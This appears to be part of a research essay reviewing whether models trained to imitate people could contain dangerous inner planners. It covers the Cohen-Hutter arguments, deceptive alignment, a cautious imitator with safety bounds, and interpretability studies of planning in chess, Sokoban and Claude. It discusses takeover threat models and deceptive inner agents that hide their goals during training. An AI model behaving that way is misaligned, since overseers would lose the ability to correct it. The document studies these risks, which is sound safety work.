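Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that optimal planning looks nothing like human planning. The dangerous planner in Krueger's argument would take control of humanity's resources to secure its goal, and no person in any dataset has done that. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. A model capable of taking over the world should also be able to tell the two apart.

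They also consider contexts in which every recorded action happens to be optimal, so both kinds of planner fit. But a predictor has to account for the whole dataset, and a model that plans like a person in most contexts but optimally in a few is more complicated than one that plans like a person throughout. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this problem for Krueger's argument, but nobody could assemble one, because people generally can't recognize optimal actions. If a network learned a slightly wrong planner and a better one was close by, training would move the network to the better one.

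This argument is convincing for a planner that would take over the world at the first opportunity, but less so for milder ones. In the maze, the unlimited planner's first choice matches people's turns 95 percent of the time, and ruling it out takes 1,600 turns. If the mazes are small, the data never rule it out. Data from other contexts might help. For example, if people look only a few moves ahead in chess, a network could learn one limit and apply it to both tasks, but only if it uses the same machinery for both, which it might not.

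Krueger calls the reply a very good argument but points out that neural networks may learn through sudden insights followed by refinements. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and the period in between would be dangerous. In the maze, this period runs from 700 to 1,600 turns. In ordinary prediction training, the network's outputs during this period are used only to calculate its loss. The greater risk is that training ends before the network has learned the limits of human planning for some rare kind of decision.

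A participant in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argued that even with a good objective and good data, harmful inner agents could arise by manipulating an imperfect search for the best model. Cohen and Hutter's confidence that training will correct a nearby error depends on this search working well.

Cohen and Hutter also argue more generally that an imitator that took total control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person, because no person has ever gained such control and very few would accept human extinction if they did. In a 2024 forum discussion of their paper, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever had the ability to take control, so we can't tell from history what people would do with it. He agrees that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts it would make an AI that powerful. Vasco Grilo replied that most people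 stop taking risks for more wealth once they have enough, and a good imitator would do the same. Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists do want mass death, so safety depends on whom the system imitates.

Barnett's objection matters most here because what people have done with human abilities would be a much weaker guide to how the system would use superhuman planning, if prediction did produce it.

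### Whether a simulated plan takes effect

In a related argument, which Cohen and Hutter cite, Yudkowsky tweeted in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must have those abilities somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter go beyond the tweet and argue that the reasoning routine would find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would then control them.

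They reply that predicting people requires only human means-end reasoning. They also think the argument confuses making a plan with carrying it out. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose an imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The routine produces a list of keystrokes in the machine's memory, but nothing gets manufactured unless something sends the emails and moves the money.

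The plan would take effect automatically only if the available actions were changes to the machine's memory. But people don't plan by choosing what to write in a predictor's memory, so simulating their planning gives no reason to set up the routine that way.

This is a good reply to the claim that a simulated planner would take over the system, but it is less reassuring about an imitator that acts. If a developer connects the imitator to an email account, the system will send whatever email it predicts the person would send next, which may be the first step of the simulated plan. A mistake about the person's goal then has real consequences. A predictor might be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what someone wants. It could do well throughout training and then occasionally produce a very good plan for the wrong goal. Perfect prediction would rule this out, but Krueger was worried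 about imperfect prediction.

### Whether an inner planner would try to affect the world

Predicting people well may also require the predictor to plan. Suppose a mathematician spends two weeks on a problem, and a predictor has to predict the answer. It can't follow every line of thought, so it has to decide which parts of the problem to work on. Cohen and Hutter attribute an argument based on such choices to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay on the proposal to build a superintelligence that only answers questions. In their version, the part of the predictor that directs attention pursues the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so this part would try to gain control.

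Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting accurately is a short-term goal, which makes a grab for power less useful. Their main reply concerns what such an inner agent would believe about its own actions, which are choices about what the network computes next. They compare two models the agent could have. In the narrow one, its actions affect only the computation that leads to the prediction. In the wide one, they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both can include detailed knowledge of the Earth, which the agent needs in order to predict people. The argument for the narrow model goes as follows:

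1. Everything the agent has experienced fits the narrow model. Computers are built to follow their programs, so its choices have never visibly affected anything outside before the prediction was complete.
2. Whatever happens after the prediction is complete has no bearing on the agent's goal.
3. The narrow model is simpler, so the agent has no reason to adopt the wide one.
4. The agent therefore won't look for ways to influence the outside world, such as exploiting a hardware fault, because it doesn't expect its actions to have any effect there.

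One possible objection to the third step is that an agent that understands the Earth well would already know about the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the agent has to work out what would happen if it did something else, which requires a rule for inserting each possible action into its picture of the Earth. The laws of physics don't supply that rule, so the wide model needs it as an extra part.

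The argument is strongest when a network trains on a fixed record, where its predictions can't change the text that comes next. When an imitator writes or acts, its outputs become part of its later context. If developers then train it with reinforcement learning, the consequences of those outputs also affect its training. The wide model could then explain things that the narrow one can't. Even while the network trains on a fixed record, text about language models and how developers train them could make the wide model easier to learn. Nobody has measured how complex either model would be inside a real network.

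The reply also applies only to an agent with its own beliefs. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the whole network can be a learned optimizer without containing a separate agent.

Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning against deceptive alignment, in which an inner agent predicts people well during training only to keep its parameters from changing, so that it can pursue a different goal after deployment. Such an agent would have to believe that its world continues after the next update and that it has a stake in its future parameters, but it could predict people accurately without either belief. They add that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

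Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove such an agent. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the agent only approves the answer. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so the agent's parameters could be better used for something else. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. They also don't fully resolve the difficulty that, if the agent's approval never varies, small changes to its parameters may barely affect the loss. Training might then leave those parameters mostly unchanged until they were needed for something else or the training method shrank unused parameters.

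### Two reasons for an inner optimizer

A predictor could contain an optimizer because it imitates people who optimize, or because it searches for good predictions. In the maze, a network might search up to ten junctions ahead for the shortest route to the exit because the walker does. This search has the same objective as the walker. Alignment researchers call it an optimizer downstream of the imitation.

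Another network might consider several possible exits and several limits on how far ahead the walker looks, then choose the combination that best explains the turns so far. This search optimizes for accurate prediction, and the imitation results from it. An optimizer upstream of the imitation like this is closer to Yudkowsky's actress. A network could contain both kinds of optimizer.

The argument from simulated reasoning concerns the downstream kind, which should plan about as well as the people it copies, unless the network gets their limits wrong in the way Krueger describes. The argument from attention concerns the upstream kind, whose search has no natural stopping point at human ability and can keep lowering the loss until only noise is left. The distinction helps in judging how each kind might become superhuman, though some people find it unnecessary and would just ask whether the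 optimizer's goals differ from the person's.

One argument that language models are mainly of the downstream kind is that they solve problems more readily when imitating a person working through them than when they must already have found the solution to predict the text. On this view, each more capable model that shows the same pattern is weak evidence that any change to the upstream kind will come late.

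Others think the predictor must eventually start to search. A faithful model of a brain would need an enormous description. A predictor that searched could instead infer facts about people from facts about the world, such as the conditions in which brains evolved, and might predict better with a shorter description. Nobody in this discussion could name a milestone at which the change would happen.

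One reply is that such a search could be too slow. Gradient descent is simple to describe but takes a vast amount of computation, and a network that learned an equally slow method of searching for explanations couldn't run it within a few forward passes. But training doesn't usually reward speed for its own sake, so a search would only have to be fast enough to fit in those passes. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what search, if any, they contain.

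### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) design an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help when it is unsure. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, presents the result as a limit on what a learned optimizer could accomplish.

The imitator weights many possible models of the demonstrator by their initial plausibility and how well they have predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, it shortlists the models with the most weight. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to that action. When the shortlisted models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

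In Cohen and colleagues' example, a travel agency employee specifies four features of a restaurant for each client. At one point, the models on the shortlist assigned one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator would choose it with the lowest of these, 0.11.

If the true model is on the shortlist, the minimum can't exceed the true probability, so when the imitator acts on its own, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action in the same situation. A model that contains a hostile planner can make the imitator ask for help more often, but it can't make a harmful action more likely.

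Write *w* for the weight the true model starts with, and α for the threshold that determines which models make the shortlist. The chance that the true model ever drops off is at most α/*w*. If θ_t is the probability of asking for help at step *t* and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

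Because the sum is finite, requests for help must become rare, though they may never stop. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But their upper bound on the imitator's probability falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability.

The travel example shows how loose these bounds can be. It has 531,441 possible models, 17 possible actions and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the true one has at most about a 5 in a billion chance of ever dropping off the shortlist, but the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help only about 487 times on average, and no client left.

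The guarantee requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among the possibilities considered from the start. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The threshold must be well below the true model's starting weight, which developers would have to estimate. The results about events also require the world to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

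A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the number of requests could grow in proportion to 1/*w*, and guessed that *w* for a human might be below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴. The reply was that this worst case requires the wrong models to make their mistakes one at a time, but almost any real observation would rule out a large share of them at once. The imitator may still need far too much help to be useful if the total weight of treacherous models is enormously greater than the weight of the true one.

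Training a neural network also normally produces one set of parameters, not a weighted list of models to compare, so the guarantee doesn't cover today's language models. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for departing too far from the original predictor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) identify a weakness in this penalty when the original predictor is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs possible models by how well they fit the data. They propose a theoretical alternative that replaces the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

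## Evidence of planning inside models trained to predict

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network plans, so researchers examine its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. They have found signs of planning in several networks, but few of those networks learned only from people.

### Reading activations and changing them

One method is to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a network's later steps from its earlier activations. Researchers record the activations in many situations, note what the network did several steps later, and fit the probe to those pairs. If the probe also works in new situations, the activations carried information about the later step, though the network may not have used it. A flexible enough probe can also work out the answer by itself, so researchers fit the same kind of probe to a network with random parameters, or to the raw input,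 and check how much worse it does.

The other method is intervention. The researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a different future step, then checks whether the network's behavior changes to match. A matching change is stronger evidence because it shows that the behavior depends on the information.

The two methods can give very different results. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network for a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. One probe predicted the player's future directions with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false predictions) of 72 percent. But when the researchers used this probe to change the activations, the player's move changed as intended only 7 percent of the time. For the directions of the boxes, the figures were 86 and 49 percent.

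Interventions need a comparison too, because a large enough disturbance changes what any network does. A careful experimenter also makes random changes of the same size and compares the effects.

A plan that controls behavior doesn't have to come from search. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. Someone who has memorized a chess opening has a plan but hasn't searched for it. Search is a more likely explanation if several candidate plans are active at once, bad ones disappear, extra computation improves the plan, and this also happens in situations unlike those in training.

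An intervention can also show that a model didn't rely on memorization alone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorized. But the researchers found intermediate activations for Texas, and when they replaced these with activations for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce that change. They also found such a link, so the model was using the shortcut and two-step reasoning in parallel.

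### A network trained on people's chess games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies networks whose training best fits the question about predicting people. The networks learned only to predict the next character in written records of 16 million Lichess games. They were given no board, rules or player ratings. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

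A probe could read the contents of 99.6 percent of the squares from this network's activations, compared with 74.7 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this internal board, Karvonen picked a piece it was about to move and erased that piece from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. The erasure raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent.

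Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network, so the trained network had evidently learned to estimate skill. Karvonen then took the average difference in activations between strong and weak players' games and either added it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. The table gives the larger network's win rate, in percent, against the weakest level of Stockfish.

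| Starting position | No change | Estimated skill raised | Estimated skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between bad players, so the network predicts more bad moves. Raising its estimate of the players' skill recovers ability it had but wasn't using. This is good evidence that an imitator can be more capable than its play shows, as in Yudkowsky's example of the actress. It isn't evidence of superhuman ability, since Karvonen judges that the average player in the data, rated about 1690, is better than the network.

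Karvonen's findings aren't evidence of planning either. The network's internal board reflects the moves already played, and its skill estimate reflects how strong the players are. Karvonen didn't test whether the network represents future moves.

### A network trained to match a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Leela Chess Zero, one of the engines that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared with Maia. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but the paper studied the network alone. The network learned from searches by an earlier version of Leela, not from human games. For each position, it learned to predict how much of the search went to each move, using the same kind of loss that language models minimize. In effect, it learned to imitate a planner, and it has to predict in 15 layers what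 the planner worked out by examining many positions.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and a rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's move while it is choosing the knight's.

A probe could predict where the piece would land on the third half-move in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random parameters. For the intervention, the researchers changed one detail of the board so that a different move became best, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into a run on the original. Copying the activations for the square where the third half-move lands lowered the odds of the right first move by enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to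 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square would reduce it only to 37 percent.

One number in the twelfth layer controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first's. There are about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting this one alone to zero would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.

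These results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose an earlier one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied look-ahead using 609 puzzles that have two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the activations for one first move made the network favor the other. Disrupting those for the third half-move of one line often had the same effect, which suggests that the network was comparing where each line would lead. Cruz also found effects from the fifth half-move and weak ones from the seventh, which appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The same parts of the network seemed to handle several of these distances, which is consistent with a general procedure. But Cruz concedes that the evidence can't definitively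 distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The network can find the right move internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead hadn't failed, because the same tests for it gave similar results on these puzzles and on the ones the network solved.

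The likely cause is that the late layers generally favor safe play. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

The search that Leela's network was trained to imitate would have done much better, since it spent most of its effort on the right move in 99.4 percent of these puzzles. Krueger worried that an imitator of planners would plan better than they do, but here the imitator did worse. Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles that the network got wrong, so this doesn't measure the average gap between the two. The search also looks so far ahead that a 15-layer network has little room to exceed it. A network that imitated a player who looks only two half-moves ahead would be a fairer test of Krueger's worry.

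### Plans learned from rewards

The clearest planner that researchers have found learned from rewards, without a demonstrator. It plays Sokoban, the box-pushing game described above, in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network lost a little reward for each step, gained some for each box on a target, and received a bonus for finishing the level. It also has a memory that carries over from step to step.

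Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They used probes to predict, from the activations for each square, which way a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows, these predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the first route was blocked and the arrows shifted to a longer one.

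Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to favor the long one. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with around 30 percent after random changes. Changes meant to reroute boxes worked less often, in 56 to 81 percent of cases, but still much more often than random changes.

Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps, the arrows matched the player's eventual moves more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes gains this time by moving the player in circles, and that its plan changes 60 percent faster then than at other times. They could read the future movements of boxes about 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared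 their values, and tentatively concluded that it doesn't search in that sense.

A later paper found some of the missing machinery. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe how the network builds a route:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
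3. At a wall or another obstacle, it writes a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases the steps that led there.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

The researchers used a level with two equally good routes to test the last step. When they cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also made the extension step 1.4 times as strong. The network then solved a level 40 squares wide after training only on 10-by-10 levels, which it couldn't have done with stored responses to particular levels.

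This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a planning procedure nobody designed. It is weak evidence about predictors, because planning directly increased this network's reward, while it helps a predictor only where it improves predictions of what someone else will do.

### Preparing for later words

Preparing for later words can help a language model predict the next one. In a forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the Anthropic researchers gives a small example. When someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, the answer is "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", a model has to anticipate the word after it.

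Training can also encourage a model to prepare for tokens further ahead, because it lowers the loss on a whole text at once. The model may do work at one token that helps only at a later one, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls pre-caching. The paper uses "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, in which the model computes what it needs for the next token and some of that happens to be useful later. A probe could read future words in either case. Transformers learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that required it. Small language models trained on ordinary text did little pre-caching, while larger ones showed more.

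How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the kind of text it is producing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much the computation before the first output has in common with the activations at each later token. On texts generated from a simple grammar, the overlap was mainly with the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it stayed fairly high at greater distances, even in networks trained only on next-token prediction. This makes sense because the first step of a route can depend on where the route ends, while a grammar mostly constrains neighboring words. But an overlap, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the early computation causes the later choice.

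*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar decline with distance in Llama and Qwen models that generated a series of random items. As the context filled up, the activations predicted later items much better, accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation in Llama and close to all of it in Qwen. The paper describes this as the model settling into a plan, but a longer series may make its continuation easier to predict even without one.

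The best evidence of planning from intervening on a language model comes from a study of rhyming. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and only then find a rhyme. When they suppressed both and added activations for "green" at the line break, "green" became more likely as the last word. The same change at any other token had no effect.

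Two candidate words were active at once, which is a small step toward search. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning. They also say that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of prompts, and that the examples they published are ones where it worked. The result therefore shows that such planning happens but doesn't establish how often.

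Claude 3.5 Haiku had training beyond prediction, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the planning. Prediction training alone could plausibly have produced it. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, and a model that guesses the rhyme early will better predict the words leading up to it. In a base model reading someone else's poem, the activations for "rabbit" would be a forecast of the poet's rhyme, and the same forecast would work as a plan when the model writes its own poem.

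### Fitting a rule to the text so far

Some networks may contain an optimizer that doesn't plan actions. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction teaches a transformer to fit a small model to each sequence as it reads, using gradient descent inside the forward pass. This changes a temporary set of numbers in the network's activations but leaves its parameters fixed.

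Suppose each number in a sequence is the previous one times an unknown Φ, and the network has seen 1, 2 and 4. It could measure how badly a guess fits with

$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2-\Phi)^2 + (4-2\Phi)^2\right]$$

The slope of this loss is 5Φ − 10. If the network started with a guess of Φ = 1 and moved downhill by a tenth of the slope each time, its next guesses would be 1.5 and 1.75. Its prediction for the next number would improve from 4 to 6 to 7, while the right answer is 8. If each update takes a layer or two, a deeper network can make more updates and get closer. The paper shows mathematically that simplified transformers can minimize losses of this type.

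If the hypothesis is right, prediction training produces a learned optimizer. It would be an upstream one, because its objective is to fit the sequence so far. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a regression line isn't agentic behavior. The objection seems fair, since nothing in this process chooses actions for their effects. Still, the process shows how a network could get better at predicting a particular writer while its parameters stay the same.

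### Whether anything resembles a lasting goal

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network settles whether agentic learned optimizers exist. They point to its planning process and to the values it attaches to routes, which differ from the reward it was trained on. The network lost reward for every step during training, but the values don't reflect the number of steps. It prefers short routes only because they connect to a target first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

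Whether this meets the definition in Hubinger and colleagues depends on how explicitly a network has to represent its objective. The preference for getting boxes onto targets lasts in the sense that it is built into the parameters and applies to every level, but it covers only the boxes and targets in view. The researchers describe no sign of a preference about anything beyond the level, such as whether the network will get to play another.

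The other goals are even more short-lived. Claude's planned rhyme matters for only one line, and a Φ fitted to one sequence is useless for the next. Leela's late layers push the network toward safe moves in many kinds of position, but this is more like a habit than a goal, since it sometimes makes the network miss a checkmate.

None of this rules out longer-lasting goals in larger models. The studies of games mostly looked for things the researchers had specified in advance, such as the direction a box would move next. A probe for box directions can't detect a goal the researchers didn't look for. The poetry was only a few dozen words long, which gave the model little opportunity to pursue a long-lasting goal.

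### Changing only the demonstrator

None of these studies isolates the effect of imitating a planner. Leela's network imitates one and looks ahead, but look-ahead might help any network that has to predict good chess moves. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train two copies of one network on the same chess positions, each labeled with a different demonstrator's moves. One demonstrator would search exactly three half-moves ahead, and the other would apply a fixed rule to the current board without searching. The experimenter would then use the probes and interventions from the Leela study on both copies.

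| Look-ahead in the copy trained on the planner | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No more than in the other copy | Imitating a planner adds nothing |
| Some, but less than three half-moves | The network replaces part of the planning with rules of thumb |
| Three half-moves | It copies the planner, limit included |
| More than three half-moves | It plans further than its demonstrator, as Krueger feared |

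The second copy would be a better baseline than a network with random parameters. A network that knows chess can often guess a later move from the position, so some of the gap between 92 and 15 percent in Leela may come from knowledge of chess rather than look-ahead. The demonstrators would need to play about equally well and be about equally hard to predict. Leela's own network couldn't be the demonstrator that doesn't plan, because it already looks ahead.

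The choice of training positions also matters. If looking three half-moves ahead is always enough to find the best move, the training data contain no evidence of the demonstrator's limit, as with the small mazes in the example of the walkers. A model trained on such positions is the most likely to plan further ahead than the demonstrator. The experimenter should therefore train one pair of copies on these positions and another pair on positions where the limit leads to mistakes, then test both pairs on puzzles that require looking five half-moves ahead.

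The comparison could also use human demonstrators. Lichess records how much time players had, so one copy could learn from people's one-minute games and another from the same people's long games. Maia-3 represents each square as a token, as Leela does, so the existing tools should need little adaptation. The comparison would be less clean, because people still plan a little in fast games and make more mouse slips.
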